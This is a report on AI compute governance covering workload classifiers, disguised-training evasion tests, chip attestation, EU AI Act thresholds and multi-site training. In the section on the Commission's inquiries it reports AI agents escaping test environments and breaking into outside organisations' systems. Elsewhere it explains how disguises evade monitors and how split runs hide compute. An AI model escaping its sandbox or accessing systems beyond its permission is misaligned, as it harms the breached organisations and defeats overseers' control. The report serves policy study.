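The MIT Supercloud Dataset has readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and early classifiers trained on it identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But *Governing Through the Cloud* warned that researchers in this field had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, with standard software and on few types of hardware. Real customers' jobs are more varied, and a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

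Rahman and Tajdari ran a larger test in 2026. They took nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered training, inference and other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also worked on chips that were not in its training data, with accuracy above 99 percent when they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth.

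Taking these readings does not slow the customer's job. An earlier method relied on detailed profiling of the chip, which added 12 to 53 times the normal running time, far too much for a commercial cloud.

The classifier wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the work that was not training. A provider that applied it to 10,000 such jobs would get about 300 false alarms. The provider could reduce that number by checking only customers with thousands of chips, or by requiring a higher probability before flagging a job, at the risk of missing some training.

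Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether customers could disguise training. Over five rounds, they designed new disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. Against types of disguise missing from its training data, the classifier was right 95.2 percent of the time on average, or 92.2 percent when they included attackers who had studied how it worked. In the hardest case it detected only 43 percent. It detected every type of disguise that used several GPUs at least 99.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging for frontier training, which always uses many GPUs, but their largest tests used only eight GPUs in one machine.

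These results hold only if the readings are genuine. A customer renting machines normally cannot alter the readings, because the provider controls the underlying software. That control lets the provider alter them, so a regulator who suspects the provider needs another source of data.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a sensor that an inspector could own. They clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 types of non-AI work. From these recordings, a classifier could distinguish training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power use during the update at the end of each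 step, when the chip is mostly moving data.

They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. A classifier trained without examples of the disguise being tested detected three of the four types at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth between 48 and 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent after they added a rule to check for the power drop. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. A developer would therefore need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours to do the same amount of training, a large added expense for a run that already costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

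The method's practical weakness is that an inspector has to enter the data centre, fit the probes and probably leave someone to watch over them. The experiment also used one chip, and its largest model had 21 billion parameters, much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

Most of this work is on Nvidia hardware, but LUMI, the European supercomputer in Finland, uses AMD chips. *Minos* (2026), a study of power management in computing clusters, found that power patterns also differ between workloads on AMD's MI300X. Inference with a Llama model caused frequent power spikes, while a scientific program left the chip almost idle between occasional large bursts. This suggests the approach could work on AMD chips, although the comparison did not include training.

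None of these experiments involved monitoring a cluster of thousands of chips, but a provider may not need such fine distinctions at that scale. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes simple limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of connections between machines. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only some counts as possible training, which an inspector can investigate. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, the paper proposes a limit of around 10^24 on total operations, to catch runs that a developer has split up. This lower limit produces more false alarms, but few customers rent enough chips to cause one. Fake activity does not help a customer stay below the limits, because it adds to the total computation.

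### What works now, and where it stops

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI hardware, from currently deployable to speculative. The currently deployable methods include billing records, classification of cooperative customers' workloads, rough power monitoring, physical inspection and account suspension. Ansari wrote in April that no one had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. The experiments by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp have begun that testing.

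Electricity meters for a whole building are much less informative than a probe on one chip. They can show that a large cluster is busy, but Ansari notes that distinguishing AI training from a climate simulation requires other evidence.

In Ansari's assessment, a more lasting limit is that each provider's metadata covers only its own machines. If the members of a federation share nothing, classification can still work because each may recognise training on its own chips, but none can estimate the workload's total compute.

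If a broker sold the capacity, the broker has the billing records and the data center's owner has the power and network readings. Neither can match a customer's name to a pattern of use without the other's data.

Seferis and Fist avoid this problem by assuming that fewer than ten providers can train frontier models, and that all of them identify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The providers could report customer numbers instead of names. Hyperscalers might manage this, but a federation of small clouds would first have to create the reporting system.

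Monitoring of inference is no more advanced. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that 15 of 20 methods for governing inference build on technology already in commercial use, but that none was adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. A state could be in that position if its national cloud serves its own government's models.

### What encryption hides

Many customers choose a sovereign cloud to keep foreign companies and governments from reading their data. Two technologies that help with this also limit what a provider can see.

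With customer-held keys, the customer encrypts its stored files and keeps the key or gives it to a company it trusts. A provider that received a foreign warrant could then hand over only unreadable files. But chips normally have to decrypt data before training on it, and someone who controls the machine might read it then.

Confidential computing protects the data during this stage too. The chip runs the customer's job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the operator's own software cannot look into. Nvidia has built one into the H100, and Intel and AMD offer similar protection in their processors. A provider still has to allocate machines, supply electricity and carry network traffic, so much of the evidence remains available:

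| Evidence | What it indicates | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Visible |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines share a job | Volume and timing visible |
| Internet traffic | Whether the job may be serving users | Volume and timing visible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what pattern | Visible |
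| Readings from inside the chip | Training, inference or other work | Depends on what the chip maker lets the operator read |
| Code, data and weights | What the customer is building | Hidden |

A provider can still estimate how much compute a customer uses when the customer encrypts everything. It cannot learn whether the training data included dangerous biological sequences, for example, but it should not be able to learn that on an ordinary cloud without the customer's permission either. A regulator therefore loses less information to confidential computing than it may seem.

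Confidential computing could even give regulators a new way to check compliance. A program inside the protected area could confirm that the developer ran a required safety test, or that training stayed below a threshold, and release only that result. Ansari thinks this needs more research before governments can depend on it. Ansari cites an earlier report that the protection on GPUs did not yet cover jobs spread over several of them, although Nvidia had said its next generation might add this. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the security of Intel's older system, SGX, and makers of such systems generally do not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

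Physical signals can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used them to work out a model's design and weights, so a probe that helps an inspector recognise training might also help a spy steal the model. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when it used only one in every 256 readings, so a regulator could require slower probes, which would probably expose less.

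### Attestation and location checks

If a regulator does not trust the data centre's operator, it can try to get evidence directly from the chip. In attestation, the chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key, which Nvidia permanently stores in the H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. A verifier then sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report that includes this number and a description of the firmware. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, an operator cannot answer with an old report.

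Cloud customers already use attestation to check that they are getting the protected machine they paid for. Ansari thinks governments could build on this commercial technology in the near term, but that attestation strong enough to resist a state with physical possession of the chips needs more research. Designers built the existing features to protect customers from one another's software and did not plan for an owner who takes the chip apart.

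Attestation alone also reveals little about the workload, because a genuine chip with approved firmware can train any model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be reliable against a dishonest operator only if the chip protected its readings from tampering and signed them before sending them, and the monitoring software could prove that no one had replaced it.

Regulators would ideally have a meter on each chip that counted operations. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and an operator may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms of this kind, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Until then, older chips without meters would do much of the world's computing.

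Location checks are closer to use. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a 10-millisecond round trip must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly, so the real distance is usually shorter. Measurements from several servers narrow down the chip's location. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimated that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years.

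A location check could help find smuggled chips, provided that the secret key stays inside the chip. It would help less with remote access, because the measurements could correctly place a chip in Frankfurt while a customer in Shanghai was renting it. Only the provider's customer records would show that.

### Distrust of reporting chips

Attestation allows a regulator to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the data centre's operator. That suits the United States, which can give orders to Nvidia. It would be against the interest of a government building a sovereign cloud to depend less on American companies, because that government would have to believe that the chips report only what Nvidia says they report, and that Washington will not make Nvidia change this in a later firmware update.

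Tampering would be difficult to check for. Ansari argues that a state could not realistically alter thousands of finished chips one at a time, but that a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging would affect a whole production run. Ansari discusses this as a threat to the monitoring system, but a country that imports chips has the same reason to worry about the exporter.

Proposals to stop chips remotely make the suspicion worse. In one scheme, a GPU would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance if its licence expired. In another, it would stop working if it could not prove its location. Hospitals and ministries that ran AI services on such chips would depend on a foreign authority to keep them going. Ansari compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off their reactors.

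Chip makers could publish the design of the security processor so that importing countries could examine it. This would help, but a published design does not prove that the factory followed it. Several governments could also share control, so that no single government could stop a chip. Ansari found no detailed design for such an arrangement. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an approach that requires less trust, using timing and memory measurements that indicate whether a GPU is busy even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

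External probes don't require trusting the chip manufacturer, so a French regulator could fit its own in a French data centre and trust the results. But the American government would have to accept the regulator's word, unless France let American inspectors in.

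## The EU AI Act's compute threshold

Under the European Union's AI Act, the duty to notify when a model reaches the compute threshold falls on the company that develops the model, which the Act calls the "provider". A cloud company that only rents out the chips does not have to notify anyone. If the developer offers the model in the EU, the duty applies however many clouds it uses and wherever they are. Splitting a training run among sovereign clouds does, however, make the developer's compute figure harder to check.

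### What the threshold triggers

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". This is a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

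The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. A developer training on rented chips would probably have to arrange some of that protection through its contracts with the chips' owners, so the Act can affect cloud companies indirectly. Lighter duties, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data, apply to general-purpose models well below the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

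*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large run starts, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total compute in advance. A developer that plans to exceed 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model is finished, and one that expects to stay below has to track its compute in case its estimate was wrong. The notification includes the compute to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer estimated it.

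The developer can argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must provide evidence, such as benchmark scores showing that the model is well behind the best models. The European Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so this argument should be easier to make at 1.1 × 10^25 than at 10^26. A developer cannot argue that its safeguards have made a capable model harmless, because the law already requires safeguards. The duties apply while the Commission decides and end if it accepts the argument, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

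The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the developer.

### Which compute counts

Developers generally have to count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. This includes initial training, later fine-tuning, and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

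The guidelines leave out some large items, including tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can access. They also leave out the training of a "parent" model used in distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A cloud's meter would therefore give a different total from the legal one:

| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? | Visible to the cloud that trains the model? |
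|---|---|---|
| Initial training and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if all of it happens there |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Only if the developer generates it there |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Yes | Only if the developer trained them there |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Often |
| Failed experiments | No | Often |
| Training the parent model for distillation | No | Only if the developer trained it there |

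A cloud provider that hosts many experiments will overestimate the compute that counts toward the legal threshold, and one that hosts only the main training run may underestimate it. Even a hyperscaler that measured usage perfectly would need the developer to explain what each job was for.

The exclusions can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for initial training, 0.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer has to notify the European Commission. If it had published the synthetic data, it could have excluded the compute used to generate it and stayed below the threshold at 9 × 10^24. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, but it has warned that the list of exclusions may change.

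### Developers who modify a model

Many organisations that use sovereign clouds will adapt an existing model because this costs much less than training one from scratch. Under the guidelines, such an organisation normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The organisation's documentation then has to cover only its own changes.

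Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the one-third limit is about 1.3 × 10^25. A national laboratory could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to adapt it, more than the 10^25 threshold for a new model, without normally becoming its legal provider. If the laboratory did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Developers of leading models often keep their training compute secret, so organisations that build on those models could face this lower limit.

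The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are now large enough to qualify, and says the rule is mainly for the future. For now, if a government adapts a foreign model on its own cloud, the original developer will usually keep the duties for the underlying model.

Under the guidelines, if a consortium has a model built and releases it, the coordinator is usually the legal provider, although the consortium itself might be. The Commission would decide case by case. A federation of clouds that commissioned a shared model would therefore be wise to settle who is responsible before training began.

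### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulate the developer rather than its cloud. Both set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

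The revenue test suits commercial laboratories better than sovereign AI. A state-funded laboratory with little revenue could exceed 10^26 FLOP without having to publish a framework. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, and the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

### A run on four national clouds

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally among four national clouds, so each performs 3 × 10^25. Assume for now that training across four sites is efficient. With H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a 90-day run would need about 38,600 chips, or about 9,650 in each country.

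If each country required its cloud to report customers that used more than 10^26 FLOP, no cloud would have to report this run, because each would supply only 30 percent of that amount.

The developer's duty under the AI Act does not change. Its planned total is twelve times the EU's threshold, so it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, probably before training starts. The actual totals would develop as follows:

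| Day | Whole run | Each cloud | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 | The run crosses the EU's threshold |
| 30 | 4 × 10^25 | 10^25 | A cloud-level report set at 10^25 would be due |
| 75 | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | The run crosses the California and New York thresholds |
| 90 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Training ends, with no cloud-level report at 10^26 |

Lowering the cloud-level reporting threshold to 10^25 would require all four clouds to report this run, but the developer could avoid this by splitting the run across 13 clouds. A threshold on the developer's total compute applies however the run is split. However, a developer could hide a run by leaving it out of its notification, and no single cloud could contradict the developer.

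### Checking the developer's figure

The developer has the most useful records. Its training logs show how much data the model processed, and its invoices show how many chips it rented and for how long. The Commission could estimate training compute once from the logs and again from the invoices, as in the JRC's comparison of the two methods. Under the guidelines, developers should document their assumptions, so an official could also check for a wrong utilisation figure or a missing batch of synthetic data.

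The Commission has strong powers to inspect the model itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) adds that access can include the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators were doing.

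A finished model does not show how much compute went into training it. The weights reveal the number of parameters, but the usual estimate also requires the number of training tokens. The Commission's guidelines include two unnamed small models of almost the same size. One has 1.5 billion parameters and took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the other has 1.7 billion and took 3.7 × 10^23. The second took more than twice as much compute because its developer trained it on twice as much data. Access to the infrastructure that hosts a model may not help either, since the developer could have trained the model somewhere else.

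An independent check would therefore need the clouds' own records. In the example of four national clouds, the Commission would have to add up about 21 million H100-hours from each. Its powers over general-purpose models apply to developers, so it could demand the developer's copies of the invoices. But these would not reveal a fifth cloud that the developer had left out. To find it, the Commission would need voluntary help from cloud companies, or from governments with legal power over them.

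A large deception might still be difficult. To report a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP as below the EU's threshold, a developer would have to hide almost 92 percent of its compute. Experts who saw the model perform as well as the best ones would have good reason to doubt the developer's account. Small errors near the threshold are harder to detect. A developer whose true total was 1.2 × 10^25 could report 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold but within the 30 percent margin that the guidelines allow for honest estimates.

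Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more direct check. Auditors would receive detailed, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and inspectors might later visit to see whether the chips matched the reports. This could expose an undeclared run. But reports from large data centres would miss a run spread over many smaller centres, and adding up anonymous reports would again require a common identifier for each developer.

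Employees could also reveal that a reported figure was false. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation and has launched a tool for whistleblowers. A training run on four clouds involves many engineers, any of whom might know if the total was wrong.

The Commission's AI Office also needs enough experts to examine the evidence. According to Agence Europe, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in the months before its powers began. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Scientific Panel can help classify models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and compute measurement was among the skills the Commission sought when recruiting the panel.

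### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder reported that European authorities had very little information about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although the British AI Security Institute had tested it. OpenAI offered access to a new model at about the same time. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began.

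The Commission used its new powers quickly. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that by 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models hacked outside organisations. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's Claude gained access to three organisations during testing.

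Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

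The Commission is preparing formal investigations that could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Stanciuc (2026) reported their account on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the two companies' replies.

The inquiries show that the Commission can get answers from American developers without controlling the data centres they use. Its leverage comes from control over access to the European market. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there, and the Commission can fine the developer or require it to withdraw the model. In urgent cases, the Commission's implementing act lets it block a model before opening formal proceedings. The Commission would have the same leverage over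 a developer that trained its model on four national clouds.

But so far the companies have only answered questions. The Commission has not yet had to enforce a fine or a demand for access against either company, and neither inquiry appears to concern a compute figure. Stopping sales in Europe would also not stop a training run elsewhere.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and both incidents happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported similar doubts in September, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as failures of risk assessment.

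The Commission's guidelines support this broader reading. They treat a model's life as starting with its initial training, and require the developer to manage its risks from then on. But if a court preferred the narrower reading, a developer could train a very large model and use it for its own research for months before most of the Act's duties applied.

The Act constrains a developer even less if it never enters the European market. Under the guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that brings the model into Europe as part of its own product becomes the legal provider. Internal use can still count as entering the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A government outside Europe that trained a model on its own cloud for its own ministries would probably be beyond the Commission's reach.

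### What training compute misses

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Governments often discover a model's abilities after training, or even after release, whereas the developer can predict its training compute in advance. Belfield explains that regulators therefore use compute to decide which models need closer examination.

This proxy becomes less accurate when a model improves by means other than more training compute. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe how a user can use more compute on each answer, connect the model to tools, or give it restricted assets such as classified data. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to two tools, a code browser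 and a debugger, and it became the first such system to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. Specialised data may have the largest effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would.

Developers can also use these methods to stay below a threshold. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to do this, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model and using unusually large amounts of inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model made many attempts at each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and Goemans and colleagues say that such substitution works only within limits. Hooker, whom Ansari also cites, argues that the relationship between training compute and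 risk is too unstable for thresholds to be a sound basis for regulation.

The EU's counting rules also leave a gap for distillation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example used its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model to generate training data for a smaller one, and spent 5 × 10^24 FLOP on generating the data and training the smaller model. The smaller model might inherit much of the larger one's ability, but its compute total under those rules would be half the threshold. Another country's cloud could then run it for millions of users without the presumption applying.

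Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Ansari considers them useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but insufficient for governing what happens after training. Goemans and colleagues likewise want to keep the rules for models and add rules for AI systems, companies, agents and clouds. The Act already works partly this way, because a model that crosses the threshold remains subject to risk assessment throughout its use, and the assessment covers any improvements its developer makes after release.

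The threshold still catches frontier models, and it probably catches more models than it needs to. Belfield put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, these could perform 10^25 operations in about four hours and 10^26 in less than two days, although no developer would use all its chips for one training run. The EU's legislators described 10^25 FLOP as an "initial threshold" for regulators to adjust as technology changes, in a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and the Commission has the power to adjust it.

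Estimates of how many models exceed the threshold are unreliable. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* reports 12 as of April 2026 and attributes the count to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 by mid-2025. The number above 10^26 FLOP is even less certain, because leading developers seldom publish their training compute. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include each model's training compute.

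Raising the threshold would exempt some older and weaker models, but it would not help the Commission find a small model that becomes dangerous through distillation, tools or heavy inference. The Commission can designate such a model if it learns what the model can do, but it may never be able to test one that runs on a national cloud serving only that country's government.

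## Training one model across many sites

The example of a training run on four national clouds assumed that four sites would train a model as efficiently as one. With ordinary methods they would be far slower, because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data from the other sites. Newer methods remove most of that waiting, but they make the model somewhat worse. Large companies already train across their own data centres. Research institutions and open networks have done it too, but only with much smaller models.

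### Why chips normally sit together

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, the direction in which to change every weight to reduce the model's errors. Data parallelism divides this work among several groups of chips, each of which holds a full copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step to keep their copies identical. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model.

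Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, give an example in which a batch takes four seconds to process. If the data exchange that follows takes one second, the chips work 80 percent of the time. Over the public internet the exchange might take a minute, and the chips would then work only 6.25 percent of the time. Larger models make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

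Developers of large models also split each copy among many chips, which then exchange intermediate results within a single training step. These exchanges require even faster links and usually stay inside one data centre. Most methods for training across sites therefore reduce only the exchanges between full copies. Each site still needs a tightly connected cluster large enough to hold the whole model.

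### Training with fewer exchanges

The simplest remedy is local SGD, which dates from the late 2010s. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. In local SGD, each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps before the sites average their weights. With 100 local steps, they need a hundredth as many exchanges. In the internet example, the chips would work for 400 of every 460 seconds, or 87 percent of the time. With 500 local steps, they would work 97 percent of the time.

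The copies diverge in the meantime, so their average may be a worse model than ordinary training would have produced. Google DeepMind researchers reduced this loss of quality in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. DiLoCo averages the differences θ − θₘ over all sites, where θ is the shared weights at the start of a round and θₘ is the weights at site m after its local steps. It then passes this average as a gradient to a second, "outer" optimiser.

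Suppose one weight starts at 2.00 and four sites move it to 2.10, 2.14, 2.06 and 2.10. Local SGD sets the weight to the average, 2.10. DiLoCo takes the average movement of 0.10, scales it, and adds momentum from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been rising for several rounds moves further. Epoch AI reports that the DiLoCo researchers could use up to 500 local steps with only a small loss in performance.

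Streaming DiLoCo followed in 2025. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn while training continues, so the sites no longer need a very fast link to send everything at once. Other researchers compress what the sites send by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes. A site can store whatever it left out and add it to a later exchange.

All the sites still had to keep pace with one another, and one broken machine could hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this constraint. Each group of chips, called a learner, sends fragments to a central synchroniser and keeps training without waiting for a reply. The synchroniser merges the fragments once a minimum number of learners have reported. In most of the experiments the minimum was one, and the synchroniser waited briefly for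 others if time allowed. A learner that fails can copy the current state from another and rejoin.

A test of the system simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system that could continue on its remaining chips. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored 69.8 and 69.7 on text benchmarks. The failures were simulated, however, and the physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

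*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

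Researchers disagree about how much these methods reduce model quality. Epoch AI cites experiments in which training across eight sites instead of one had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. But Douillard, Rush and colleagues matched conventional training with eight learners on models of up to 9 billion parameters, and Kryś and colleagues cite evidence that the methods work better as models grow. These tests all used models far smaller than today's best, so the loss at frontier scale is uncertain.

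Even if the run on four clouds needed 1.5 times as much compute as an equivalent centralised run, the difference would matter little to a regulator. The developer would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to get a model about as good as a centralised run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would produce, and even the smaller figure is eight times the EU's threshold. The law counts all operations, efficient or not, so a developer that splits its training reaches the threshold with a slightly weaker model.

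### One company with several data centres

Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates distant sites, and "decentralised" when a community provides the chips and no central body is in charge. Frontier developers already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, although neither company has said how far apart the sites were. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Google has several large data centres in each of two regions, one in Ohio and the other in Iowa and Nebraska.

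A company that can lay its own fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI worked out how to train one model at 23 sites in the eastern United States, which would together use 10 gigawatts of power. Each training step would take about five seconds, and the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients. Light would travel the 4,800 kilometres of fibre in only 24 milliseconds. Capacity is the harder requirement, because each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, about 30 times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

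The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. In 100 days the sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used in the largest training run known when Epoch AI made the estimate, which was for xAI's Grok 4.

The main reason to spread training across many sites is electricity. Utilities can supply a few hundred megawatts in many places more easily than 10 gigawatts in one. Even so, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long-distance network links can fail and every site needs its own permits and skilled workers.

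This kind of training causes the least trouble for compute governance. The company knows how many chips it used at each site to train the model, and its home government can demand the total. A country hosting one site would see only part of that total, but it would know whom to ask for the rest. The law would also have to define when linked data centres count as one, which the American rule of November 2026 attempts to do.

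### Institutions pooling national machines

A shared run on public supercomputers is closer to a federation of sovereign clouds, because nobody owns all the machines. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model on three supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The sites were up to 7,400 kilometres apart. Snellius has Nvidia chips, the other two have AMD chips, and each facility has its own job queue.

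The model had only 0.6 billion parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.7 after training at three sites and 28.2 after training at one. A version trained on just two supercomputers, LUMI and Snellius, did worse, at 37.5. It processed 55,000 tokens per second, compared with 192,000 on Snellius alone, so adding LUMI made training more than three times slower.

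Some of this loss is avoidable. The sites exchanged weights every 100 steps. In a separate test on LUMI, exchanging weights and saving checkpoints took 32 percent of the time at that interval but only 5.7 percent at 1,000 steps, although longer intervals let the copies drift further apart. Unequal hardware also wasted time. In one test the faster site was idle for 75 percent of each round, which the researchers cut to 8 percent by giving it more work. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) also lists differences in chips, memory and software among the main obstacles to training across institutions.

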